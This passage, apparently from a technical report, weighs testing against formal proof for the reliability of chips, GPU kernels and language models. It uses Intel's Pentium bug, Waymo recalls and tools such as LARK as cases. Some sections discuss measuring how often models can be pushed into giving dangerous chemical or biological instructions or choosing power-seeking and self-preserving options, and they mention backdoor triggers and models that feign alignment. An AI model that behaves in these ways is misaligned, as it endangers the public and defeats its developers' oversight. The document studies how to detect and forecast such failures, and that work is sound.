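Formal verification is an obvious basis for f, since a correct proof with correct assumptions rules out whole classes of faults. It is harder to say how large f should be. Intel checked one part of the first Core i7 mainly by proof, yet three bugs in that part still reached the chips. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The approach fails for a language model's weights. People have already seen these models make mistakes, so f is zero and only the shrinking term remains.

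Even the choice of a cautious prior greatly affects how much testing is needed. Suppose an assessor wants a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will succeed. If the assessor initially considers all failure rates equally likely, 4,602 uses without a failure are enough. Salako and Muhammad replaced that prior with three ranges of failure rates, kept the total probability of each range, and assumed the worst case within them. The requirement rose to 46,861. They acknowledge that claims of extreme reliability still need prior beliefs that strongly influence the result. Conservative methods therefore reduce the amount of testing only where other evidence is already good, so most of the 1993 argument still holds.

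### Errors that strike together

Engineers protect systems against broken hardware by running several copies and taking a majority vote. Butler and Finelli examine the same idea for software. Suppose three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million (p = 10<sup>-6</sup>). If they fail independently, two or more fail together on about 3p<sup>2</sup> of inputs, or three in a trillion. If the three are identical copies, they all fail on the same inputs, so the vote is unanimously wrong on one input in a million.

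The failures of separately written programs are only partly independent. Butler and Finelli report that in 1986 Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Statistical tests rejected independence at the 99% level, and later experiments gave similar results.

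Programmers who never speak to each other can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 7% of those and none of the rest. Each version's overall failure rate is then 0.07%. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on about one input in 2 million. They actually fail together on 7% of 7% of the hard inputs, which is about one in 20,000 of all inputs, or a hundred times as often. The same reasoning applies when one company's language model checks another's.

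A test long enough to measure each version's failure rate may be far too short to reveal how often versions fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 1,000.

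Failures can also cluster in time. A service with a billion requests a day and a failure rate of one in a million might give 1,000 wrong answers every day, or it might work perfectly for almost three years and then get every answer wrong for a minute and a half. The long-run average is the same, but almost any test would find nothing in the second case. The rate of a real fault can vary considerably. For example, the misrouting of Claude requests was twenty times as common in its worst hour as when it began.

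A failure rate describes ordinary use, but an attacker can choose unusual inputs. Intel's rate for the faulty Pentium was one error in 9 billion divisions. Once Coe had published his example, however, anyone with the chip could get a wrong quotient on every attempt by repeating it. With language models, an attacker may not need a reliable trigger. If a request draws out forbidden information once in 1,000 tries, then by the rule of three, an attacker has a 95% chance of success within 3,000 tries. Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single request is likely to succeed.

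### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Researchers can learn little from a pass or fail about how close a system came to the opposite result. But language models assign a probability even to tokens they almost never produce, so researchers can measure how close a model came to a forbidden answer even when it refused.

Jones and colleagues calculate this probability for each request in a small test set, then use the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set. In an invented example, the top 1 in 100 requests has a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the top 1 in 1,000 has 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, when the number of requests grows tenfold. If each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, the top 1 in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10<sup>−2.7</sup>, or 0.2%, and the top 1 in 100,000 about 1.7%.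 A theorem about extreme values gives some reason to expect this pattern but does not guarantee it.

The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024 and their underlying base models. It used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. Some misses were much larger, so the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

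Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword that showed they were useful. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time. The team also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

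The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests a day would take six, and nobody has checked whether the pattern holds that far. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers, and it needs some tests to come close to failing. A Pentium could divide a billion random pairs correctly with no sign of the errors it would make on other pairs, and tests of a language model trained to misbehave only on one secret phrase might also show no sign of the problem.

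Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the narrower problem of estimating how often a small language model would rank one particular token first, when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model. Plain sampling that found no hits in that many runs would only show the rate to be below about one in 22,000, which is useless for comparing events this rare.

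Importance sampling makes the event more common in testing, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose a search finds inputs that tend to produce the token, and the tester draws them 10,000 times more often than normal. If 1% of the draws produce the token, the estimated rate is 1% divided by 10,000, or one in a million. The estimate will be too low if the search misses other kinds of input that produce the token. Activation extrapolation instead runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a curve to its internal values and uses the curve to calculate how often the token would appear. Both methods did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

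The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that employs Wu and Hilton, hopes to use such estimates to guard against rare but disastrous behaviour, including by models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Its *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains this motive. In a later talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton described a move to simpler networks and a conjecture that a method that analyses a network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well.

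Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that carries an approximate probability distribution through a network layer by layer, without running the network on any particular input. The method clearly outperforms sampling on wide networks of a simple type, but the weights of these networks are random rather than trained. Training makes the problem much harder. The center's *AlgZoo* says that even matching sampling on a trained network with 432 weights would be a major breakthrough. The largest Llama 3 model has almost a billion times as many weights.

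Methods that work from samples are closer to practical use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into a series of more likely steps. If each step has a one in ten chance of following from the one before, nine steps have a combined probability of one in a billion, and a tester can estimate each step's probability from a modest sample. The paper also proposes a new way to score estimates, because underestimates can hide a real danger and overestimates waste auditors' effort.

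*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* reports a test on Qwen 3 4B, an open model with about four billion weights. The aim was to identify which harmful requests, out of those the model had refused 100 times out of 100, it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. The method extrapolates along a path between the original model and a second one, and it identified these requests as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. That could greatly reduce the computation needed for testing, but a thirtyfold reduction is small compared with the millionfold gap between a thousand tests and a billion requests.

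### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks include each question only once, so their scores can hide unreliable answers. The five best models scored 96–98% on *Humanity's First Exam*, but their average fell to 85.8% when they got credit for a question only if they answered it correctly on every attempt.

If a model that scored 97% on a single try failed the same 3% of questions every time, repeating the test would leave its score at 97%. If each question instead had an independent 3% chance of error on every try, the model would answer 86% of questions correctly on all of five tries, and 54% on all of twenty. The drop that Kelly and colleagues measured shows that many errors occur on questions the models usually answer correctly. The models answered about one question in seven incorrectly at least once, whereas a single pass would show errors on only one in 25 to one in 50.

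Repeating test questions gives less information about a model's failure rate on new questions than adding different ones does. A perfect score on one pass through the exam's 544 questions would put an upper limit of 0.55% on the failure rate for questions of the same kind. Asking each question ten times would produce 5,440 answers but would not cut that limit to a tenth, because the sample would still contain only 544 different questions. The repeats would show how reliable the model is on those particular questions, which matters most to someone who plans to give it the same task every day.

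## Deciding which components are worth proving

Whether a component is worth proving depends on more than its error rate, because flaws with similar rates can cost very different amounts. Intel's 1994 division error led to a $475 million charge. Another Intel flaw that became known in 1997 had almost the same error rate on random inputs, but the company's share price rose slightly on the day it confirmed the flaw.

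### What the 1994 recall cost

Intel's $475 million charge came to 4.1% of its 1994 revenue of $11.5 billion. Quarterly profit fell from $659 million to $372 million. According to Intel's accounts, the charge covered replacing chips, material for the replacements, and writing down the value of unsold stock. An account from inside the company, *how we miscalculated*, compares the charge to half a year's research budget.

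Intel had to set aside money for replacements before it knew how many people would want a new chip. On 20 December, Intel (1994) promised a free replacement to any owner who asked, for as long as they kept the computer. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Intel, in Shift, to Offer Free Replacement of Flawed Chip*, one analyst expected 4 million replacements at up to $200 each, or $800 million, while another expected a total of $150 million to $200 million. In January, Microprocessor Report's *Most Significant Bits* (1995) estimated that the money set aside would cover scrapping half a million unsold chips and replacing another 1.5 million, about 30% of those customers already had.

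By April far fewer people had asked for a new chip. *Computers*, a Wall Street Journal article (Hill, 1995), put the number of flawed Pentium computers at 5.5 million. Consumers owned more than two-thirds of them, and at most 1% to 3% of those consumers wanted a new chip. Companies were returning about 25% of theirs. Together these requests and returns came to roughly half a million chips, less than 10% of the total. Another 1.5 million flawed chips sat unsold in a warehouse, and Intel told the newspaper that these accounted for about half the charge.

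Hill's numbers almost reverse Microprocessor Report's. They are probably more accurate, because Hill had several months of returns and a statement from Intel about the stock, but Intel never disclosed how many chips came back. If half a million owners got replacements at up to $200 each, that cost Intel at most $100 million. Adding half the charge to cover the unsold chips brings the total to less than $340 million, so the famous figure may overstate what Intel finally paid.

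It also leaves out what other people paid. Even with free replacement chips, a corporate owner would spend between $31 and $289 per computer to find the flawed machines and change the chips. Hill's percentages imply about 460,000 corporate machines, which puts the total between $14 million and $133 million. Software companies had to rewrite programs to avoid the error, and Intel's managers spent nearly two months on little else. Intel's sales did not suffer, however, and its revenue grew by 41% in 1995.

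### How much of the bill came from the error itself

The wrong quotients account for almost none of Intel's bill. Intel estimated that a user would see one error every 27,000 years, so 5.5 million machines would produce about 200 wrong results a year. Intel set aside more than $2 million for each of these. Even if the true error rate was a hundred times higher, the amount would still be over $20,000 each. The bill depended on how many flawed chips existed, how many owners wanted a replacement, and whether anyone would still buy the remaining chips.

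Hill's conclusion that Intel could have saved hundreds of millions of dollars by offering replacements immediately seems too confident. The returns cost at most $100 million, and some companies would have returned chips under any policy, so most of the saving would have to come from the unsold stock, which Intel had meant to sell while it phased in the corrected design. By December, buyers would not accept those chips. They might have accepted them in the summer, with an honest description and a promise of replacement, but nobody can now find out.

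The 1997 flaw affected the Pentium Pro and the new Pentium II. These chips often failed to set the flag that warns a program when a large negative floating-point number doesn't fit into an integer format. A message on the Interesting People mailing list puts the chance of hitting the flaw at 1 in 8.6 billion for random numbers stored in 16 bits, close to Intel's rate of 1 in 9 billion for the division error. According to *Inside the Pentium II Math Bug* (Collins, 1997), a correspondent called Dan found the flaw by running a well-known set of floating-point tests that he had translated from Fortran into C. Collins suspects that Intel either hadn't run those tests or had run them in a way that hid the flaw.

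Intel responded within days, and the Dutch trade paper Computable contrasted Intel's tone with its arrogance in 1994. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Intel Confirms Flaw in Latest Chips* that the company offered software repairs and did not expect to replace any chips.

The 1997 flaw was also milder, so Intel's better treatment of customers probably does not explain the whole difference. When a program handled such errors in one of the two possible ways, the chip still stored the correct value and omitted only the warning. Intel said that home users might at worst see a brief distortion in a game. It seems that the division error put Intel at risk of a large bill, because it had sold millions of chips that it could not repair in place, and that its handling of customers then led it to pay much of that bill. Better handling would have reduced the risk, and a proof would have removed it.

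### The loss a proof avoids

The same ingredients give a rough test for any component. A proof is worth paying for if the loss it can be expected to avoid exceeds its cost:

d × c × (repair bill + harm) > cost of the proof + cost of its upkeep

Here d is the chance that the component contains a defect that would reach users without the proof, and c is the share of such defects that the proof would catch. The repair bill is the number of units that need repair times the cost of each repair, plus the cost of any stock that becomes worthless. The harm is the number of uses before the fix, times the failure rate, times the average cost of a wrong result.

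Intel's proofs pass this test easily. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, the 20 person-years that Intel spent proving the execution cluster of the Core i7 would cost $6 million, which is worth paying if it prevents one $475 million loss in every 80 chip designs. The K5 division proof, at nine weeks of full-time work for one person, would cost about $52,000 and would need to prevent one such loss in every 9,000 designs.

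Those figures overstate the value of proof because they treat a famous disaster as the typical result of a defect. The 1997 flaw cost Intel very little, and chips ship with many errors that never make the news. If only one escaped defect in ten cost about as much as the 1994 flaw and the rest cost nothing, the Core i7 effort would have to prevent an escaped defect in one design out of eight to break even. That is still plausible for such a complex unit, but it is a much stricter requirement.

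The formula also omits some benefits. Intel's proofs replaced much of the testing it would otherwise have paid for. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, reports that formal methods gave it the confidence to ship updates every one to two months instead of three or four times a year. Companies get these benefits even if the component never had a defect, so a cautious manager may find it easier to use them to justify a proof than to use the avoided loss.

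### A worked example with a GPU kernel

Suppose a company's language model answers a billion requests a day, and the company wants to replace one of the model's kernels with a faster version that an AI wrote. The inputs below are invented, except that the first is close to the 1.8% of kernels that failed when *CompoundingKernel*'s system rechecked them.

- The chance that the new kernel has a silent defect that got past its tests is 2%.
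- A proof would catch 80% of such defects. It would miss some because proofs of kernels often ignore rounding. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, for instance, prove kernels correct in exact arithmetic and leave rounding to tests.
- The defect spoils one answer in 100,000, which is 10,000 a day, and engineers need 30 days to notice and fix it.
- A spoiled answer costs 10 cents on average, in repeated requests and lost customers.
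- The engineers' search and repair cost $170,000.

The 300,000 spoiled answers cost $30,000, so the total loss is $200,000. Multiplying by 2% and 80% gives an expected loss avoided of $3,200. Suppose AI agents could write the proof and keep it up to date for $5,000, while a human specialist would need three months and some later upkeep, for $100,000. Neither proof would be worth buying. Changing one or two of the inputs can reverse the answer:

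| Change to the example | Expected loss avoided | $5,000 proof | $100,000 proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,200 | No | No |
| Long-used kernel, 0.1% chance of a defect | $160 | No | No |
| One answer in 1,000 spoiled, but fixed in 3 days | $7,520 | Yes | No |
| Defect unnoticed for a year | $8,560 | Yes | No |
| Kernel also used in training, and a tenth of a $100 million run has to be repeated | $163,200 | Yes | Yes |
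| 100 companies use the kernel and each has the same loss | $320,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Each wrong answer costs $100 | $483,000 | Yes | Yes |

The failure rate matters less than one might expect, because a defect that causes a hundred times as many wrong answers is easier to notice and so does not last as long. The result depends most on where else the company uses the kernel, who else uses it, and what people do with the answers.

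The least certain input is d, the chance of an escaped defect. It should be the chance that remains after the quickest other checks. The ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged would have failed a very quick test with negative numbers of the right size. If a few such tests remove half the risk, the proof is worth half as much. For an operation on a single pair of 16-bit numbers, a computer can try every input, so a proof adds nothing.

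### How ease of repair changes the answer

The number of users hardly affects how much work it takes to repair a hosted model. When Anthropic undid its faulty sampling change, its customers had nothing to install. The main consequences of such a fault are the time engineers spend fixing it and the bad answers people have already received.

A kernel or training program deserves more scrutiny if its results will end up in downloadable weights than if they stay on the developer's own servers, because a developer can publish corrected weights but cannot make anyone use them. At least 97% of consumers kept an Intel chip they knew was flawed when they could have had a new one for free. Downloading a file is easier than opening a computer, but a company that has tested its product with the old weights, or trained its own version from them, has a reason not to switch, so the harm may continue for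 years after the fix.

Faults in chips are expensive to fix unless microcode can correct them, as it could for AMD's random-number instruction. Software in self-driving cars is easy to replace. A software release dated 20 August 2025 sometimes caused Waymo's robotaxis to drive on while a school bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, according to the report it filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo owns the cars, so it had no other owners to notify. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

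However, an update that is installed quickly may still not work. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that, a year later, the regulator asked whether this update had failed, because most of the known violations had happened after it.

The same thing seems to have happened on freeways. In April and May 2026, several robotaxis drove into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated 3,871 vehicles between 16 and 29 June, and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.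 It then recalled 4,488 vehicles, with staying off freeways as a temporary remedy because it had no permanent one.

For a robotaxi company, most of the cost of repairing an error comes from lost business and the work of finding a correction. Waymo can update every car within two weeks, but it has not yet found a change that keeps them all out of closed lanes. Intel, by contrast, knew exactly which table entries were wrong but had no way to correct them in chips it had already sold.

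Proof might have helped with the school buses. The cars had stopped, or were stopping, but moved again because of a rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles. "Once stopped for a school bus, stay still until the stop arm folds back" is a precise rule, and engineers could try to prove that the software which chooses the car's movements obeys it, if that software is ordinary code. Proof is harder to apply to the freeway incidents. Waymo attributed them partly to wrong priorities, which a similar rule might address, but partly to cars that failed to recognise a construction zone, and no one has a formula for what a construction zone looks like.

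### What makes a component a good candidate

A precise specification matters most because it affects both sides of the formula, reducing the work a proof takes and increasing c, the share of defects the proof can catch. Three of the five bugs that Intel's Core i7 proofs missed came from incorrect specifications. If nobody can state what a component should do, c is close to zero and no other advantage can make up for that.

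Smaller components take less effort to prove. AWS spent four years on a proved version of its permission check, the program that decides whether a customer's request may go ahead. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* that it has 2,751 lines of implementation and 11,570 lines of specification and proof, or about four lines of specification and proof for each line of working code. Writing and proving these lines took only a third of the effort, so an estimate that counted only the proof would have been far too low. Another third went into translating the result into Java, and the rest into testing and validation.

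Stable components need less proof maintenance. If AWS makes its permission check faster, the engineers have to prove the new code against the old specification. If they add a feature, they also have to change the specification and prove that existing customers will see no difference. Division never needs this second kind of work because its specification doesn't change. A kernel that engineers rewrite every month needs a new proof every month. A specialist who takes three months per proof can't keep up with that, but AI agents may be able to.

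When a component is widely reused, the work of proving it is spread over many uses. AWS runs its permission check more than a billion times a second for over 200 services, so four years of work by a large team comes to a tiny amount per decision. The new version is also three times as fast as the old one, and at that volume the speedup alone may save considerable computing time.

Finally, a component worth proving should be one that can fail silently and cause serious harm. If a component crashes when it goes wrong, engineers find out quickly and can usually restart it. A permission check can wrongly allow a request without any visible sign, which may let a stranger read private data.

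The table scores seven components from 0 (poor candidate) to 2 (good candidate) on each criterion. The scores are rough judgements based on the cases described so far.

| Component | Precise specification | Small size | Stability | Wide reuse | Silent, costly failure | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic units | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Prove completely |
| Permission checks | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Prove the decision rule |
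| GPU kernels | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Prove those in shared libraries or training; test rounding |
| Samplers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Check each result; prove if cheap |
| Compilers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Prove selected parts |
| Training code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Prove or monitor a few rules |
| Weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Test, and limit what the model can do |

Adding up the scores would be misleading. Training code and weights would both get 4, but an engineer can state and check useful rules about training code, such as "the copies stay identical". Nobody can write down the behaviour people want from the weights, beyond some narrow properties.

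A proof may not be the best way to protect a sampler, even though samplers score well on the criteria for proof. Claude's sampler lost the most probable token because of a compiler defect, and a proof of the sampler's source code would have assumed that the compiler was correct. A simple check could find the token with the highest probability in the model's output and confirm that the sampler has kept it as a candidate. This would catch the error whatever its cause, with a little extra computation for every token. Where the correct result is this easy to recognise, checking each result can be more worthwhile than proving the program that produces it.

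Kernels and compilers both lose a point on specification because they can change the order of additions, and therefore the rounding. The requirement is clear in exact arithmetic, but with rounding, someone has to decide how much difference is acceptable.

### Why prove arithmetic when models are often wrong?

A model that answers 3% of requests incorrectly would answer about 3.001% incorrectly with the defective kernel from the example. No user could notice the difference, so it is unclear why anyone would pay to remove it.

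For a company that only wants better answers on average, this objection is correct. At a billion requests a day and 10 cents per wrong answer, reducing the model's error rate from 3% to 2.9% would save $100,000 a day. The kernel defect would cost $1,000 a day in wrong answers, and there is only a 2% chance it exists. If the same money could buy either improvement, the company should work on the model.

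But frequent model errors also make other defects harder to find. Suppose a defect spoils one answer in 1,000. If the model were otherwise perfect, 3,000 graded answers would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the model is already wrong 3% of the time, testers have to distinguish an error rate of 3.1% from 3%, which takes about 320,000 graded answers for similar confidence. The model's ordinary mistakes would account for about 9,600 of those, give or take 100, and the defect would add 320. Anthropic's engineers faced this problem in 2025, when users' complaints about Claude could have been about ordinary mistakes. A defect in the components around a model can therefore last longer when the model is worse, and every day it lasts adds to the harm in the formula.

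Some defects also make the model itself worse, as the BLOOM bug did when researchers reproduced it on a small scale. A developer who spends money only on improving the model could be paying to make up for such a bug.

The objection is weakest for components that are meant to contain the model's errors. Suppose a model that manages files tries to delete something it shouldn't in one task out of 1,000, and the permission check wrongly allows one forbidden request in a million. If the two failures are independent, a wrongful deletion happens in one task out of a billion. The check is needed only because the model makes errors, so the model's unreliability is the reason to have a good check. The two failures may not be independent, though, because an attacker who can influence what the model requests will look for requests that the check wrongly allows. Testing can show that such requests are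 rare, but only a proof can rule them out, and only as far as its specification and assumptions are right.

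## Proving GPU kernels, compilers and permission checks correct

Since late 2025, several research groups have built tools that prove GPU kernels correct. One of the most complete is LARK, which Zhang and colleagues described in November 2026. Given a kernel and the PyTorch operation it should carry out, LARK uses language models to write a proof that the two give the same result. The theorem prover Lean checks every step, so a language model's mistake makes the proof fail instead of producing a false theorem.

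### How LARK handles a missing barrier

Zhang and colleagues take as their example a kernel that multiplies a 64 × 256 matrix A by a 256 × 512 matrix B. The specification is PyTorch's ordinary matrix product, which defines the entry in row a and column b as a sum of 256 products:

C<sub>ab</sub> = A<sub>a1</sub>B<sub>1b</sub> + A<sub>a2</sub>B<sub>2b</sub> + … + A<sub>a256</sub>B<sub>256b</sub>

The kernel is about 300 lines of PTX, the low-level language that Nvidia's tools translate GPU programs into. It divides C into 32 tiles, each 16 rows by 64 columns, and a group of 32 threads calculates each tile. The threads work through the 256 products in 16 slabs of 16. For each slab, they copy the numbers they need into a small shared memory, read them back, multiply them and add the products to running totals. Then they copy the next slab's numbers into the same place.

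Threads can run at different speeds, so programmers use barriers, instructions that make every thread wait until all have arrived. The faulty version of the kernel lacks the barrier between reading one slab and overwriting it with the next. A fast thread may start writing slab 4 while a slow one is still reading slab 3, and the slow thread then multiplies a mixture of the two. Tests can miss this because every thread may happen to finish reading in time on a particular GPU, even though PTX does not guarantee it.

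LARK needs a mathematical model of a GPU to prove anything about the kernel. The model records the contents of every register and memory cell and defines what each instruction does to them. Zhang's team compared each definition with a real GPU on random inputs and found that they had defined one instruction as e<sup>x</sup> when the chip computes 2<sup>x</sup>. They finalized the GPU model before checking any kernels, so a language model cannot adjust it to suit a faulty kernel.

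The model runs the threads one after another, whereas real threads run at the same time. Their steps can interleave in an enormous number of ways (two threads with ten steps each already allow 184,756 orders), and no proof could go through them all. The simplification is valid only if the order makes no difference. So LARK first has to prove that between one barrier and the next, no thread writes to a location that another thread reads or writes. If W is the set of locations a thread writes and R the set it reads, any two threads j and k must satisfy

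W<sub>j</sub> ∩ W<sub>k</sub> = ∅ and W<sub>j</sub> ∩ R<sub>k</sub> = ∅

In the faulty kernel, no barrier separates reading slab 3 from writing slab 4, so one thread's writes overlap with another's reads. The proof fails, and LARK reports two threads and the memory cell they both access. With the barrier restored, the condition holds.

Next, a language model divides the kernel into segments. The PTX code is a long list of instructions with a jump back to the start of the loop, and nothing in it marks the slabs or sums. The language model rewrites it in a form closer to "for each of the 16 slabs, do this". Inside the loop, twelve instructions become one short block that runs four times. Lean then checks a proof that the segmented version does exactly what the original list does. Segmenting adds a step, but it saves work overall on complicated kernels. When the team proved a kernel for attention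 (a central operation in language models) without segments, the run used 29% more input tokens.

The last step proves that the segmented kernel matches the specification. Like the division proof, it relies on an invariant. After j slabs, the running total for row a and column b is the sum of the first 16j products:

T<sub>j</sub> = A<sub>a1</sub>B<sub>1b</sub> + … + A<sub>a,16j</sub>B<sub>16j,b</sub>

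This is true at the start, when j and the total are both 0, and each pass through the loop adds the next 16 products. After 16 passes the total includes all 256 products, which is how the specification defines C<sub>ab</sub>. The finished theorem is that for every pair of matrices of this size, the kernel ends without a fault and leaves the product in the right place.

### What LARK has proved, and what a proof costs

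Zhang and colleagues tested LARK on twelve basic operations, such as ReLU, softmax and matrix multiplication. With GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, LARK proved 10 of the 12 PTX kernels correct. With two cheaper models, it proved only the three simplest. The team also tested five fused kernels, which each combine several operations. LARK proved all five with Claude Opus 5.5 and one with GLM 5.3. The failures came from exhausted budgets or attempt limits, not from errors in the kernels, so a missing proof is not evidence that a kernel is wrong.

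The team also made 42 altered kernels, each with one change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus or a removed barrier. LARK rejected all 42, but a tool that rejected everything would do the same, so the reasons for rejection matter more than the count. Ten kernels failed the proof that threads do not interfere, and automatic checks stopped 11 before any language model was used. A language model diagnosed another 18 as computing the wrong function. Such diagnoses can be wrong. In other runs, language models called a correct kernel faulty three times, though a second model overruled them each time. A wrong diagnosis can only waste effort, because Lean alone determines whether a proof is accepted.

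A harder test used ten kernels from published software, including vLLM and SGLang. LARK proved nine, but only after people had rewritten parts of each kernel. Many rewrites changed only the form of the code. Others changed what it does, for example by treating 64-bit index numbers as 32-bit ones. In a vLLM kernel designed for weights compressed to 4 bits, the team removed the step that decompresses them. Only one of the nine proved kernels, a normalization kernel from SGLang, computes exactly what the published version does, so the other eight proofs do not show that the published kernels are correct.

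The tenth kernel computes a softmax in llm.c, a small program for training language models. In its last pass, a thread can read a cell while another thread is writing to it, with no barrier between the two operations. In the case LARK found, thread 0 reads cell 50256 while thread 80 writes to it. The kernel discards the value, so its results are correct and comparing outputs could not reveal the race. The race would cause an error if a programmer later used that value. Changing one line removed the race, and LARK then proved the kernel correct.

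These proofs use many tokens because the language model receives most of the conversation again at every turn. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and cached. The table converts the average token counts into dollars, using list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* for Opus 5.5 and from Cloudflare, which hosts GLM 5.3.

| Proofs | Input tokens each | Output tokens each | Cost if all input is cached | Cost if none is |
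|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 basic kernels, GLM 5.3 | 315 million | 8.1 million | $117 | $476 |
| 5 fused kernels, Opus 5.5 | 107 million | 1.7 million | $56 | $464 |

Actual costs are probably near the lower figures. Zhang and colleagues put GLM 5.3's cost at $73 per proved kernel, including failed attempts, so they must have paid less than Cloudflare's prices. One unusually long run with Opus 5.5 used 222.5 million input tokens and cost between $140 and $200, which suggests $70 to $100 for an average fused kernel.

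In the earlier example of an AI-written kernel, a proof avoided an expected loss of $3,200. That was too little to justify the assumed cost of $5,000, but it easily justifies a price of $100. A company could even afford a new proof every month, but it would first have to pay for the groundwork. Adding the CUDA language to LARK took up to 39 person-days, or about $47,000 for a specialist who costs $300,000 a year, and published kernels still need rewriting by hand.

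On an Nvidia H100, the PTX versions of the proved kernels ran on average 1.46 times as fast as the best vendor library, where one existed. They were slower than Nvidia's own library on batches of matrix multiplications, partly because that library uses instructions that copy data in the background while the threads calculate. LARK rejects kernels with such instructions, so it cannot be used on some of the fastest code on current GPUs.

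### A step that a language model writes

An older tool shows why LARK's designers kept language models from stating the theorem. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, November 2025) tested 100 AI-written kernels from KernelBench and proved that 74 of them access memory safely and have no interfering threads. These safety proofs took about three minutes each on average. It also proved that 14 of the 74 match their PyTorch specifications, all of them simple kernels in which each thread calculates one output.

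In ProofWright, a language model translates the proved specification into annotations, which are formal comments in the kernel's code, and a separate verifier checks the kernel against them. If the translation is wrong, the verifier checks the kernel for the wrong properties, so people have to compare the annotations with the specification by hand.

An example in the paper shows the danger. ReLU can be written as (x + |x|)/2, which gives 2 when x is 2 and 0 when x is −2. Both the annotation and the kernel omit the brackets, leaving x + |x|/2, which gives 3 and −1 for the same inputs. This may be only a misprint, but the verifier would accept the pair because the kernel matches its annotation.

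LARK has a similar but less exposed weak point. Language models translate each PyTorch operation into Lean, and no proof shows that the translation is correct. The models write it before seeing any kernel, and LARK tests it against PyTorch on random inputs. A person can practically review it too, since one operation can serve for thousands of kernels.

ProofWright proves more than LARK about the safety of memory access. LARK's model has unlimited memory, so its theorem doesn't rule out writes past the end of a kernel's output. On a real GPU, such a write could corrupt another program's data without affecting the kernel's own answer.

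### Exact numbers or rounded ones

LARK's theorems concern exact real numbers, but a GPU rounds almost every result, so a kernel can satisfy the theorem and still give useless answers. For instance, LARK could prove correct the variance formula that lost precision in *KernelBench-Verified*, because the formula is correct in exact arithmetic.

The softmax offers an even clearer case. For inputs x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, the definition is

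y<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>x<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>x<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>x<sub>n</sub></sup>)

Most programs first subtract the largest input, M, from every x. This divides the top and bottom of the fraction by e<sup>M</sup>, so the exact answer stays the same, but the rounded answer may change. If the inputs are 100 and 100, both outputs should be 1/2. Without the subtraction, a 32-bit program has to calculate e<sup>100</sup>, which is about 2.7 × 10<sup>43</sup>, but the largest number the format can hold is about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The program therefore divides infinity by infinity and gets "not a number". With the subtraction, it calculates 1/(1 + 1), which is 1/2.

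In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025), Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues use these two versions of softmax to explain their tool, VOLTA, which proves them equal over the real numbers. VOLTA uses no language model. It runs both kernels with variables in place of numbers, as Intel's symbolic simulation did with circuits, then determines whether the resulting formulas are equal. Every check in the paper took less than three minutes. The user has to fix all sizes in advance and supply a correct reference kernel. Zhang and colleagues add that the published tests compared only the first block of threads in each kernel, which is enough only if the other blocks behave the same way. According to *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026), VOLTA also does not support kernel fusion.

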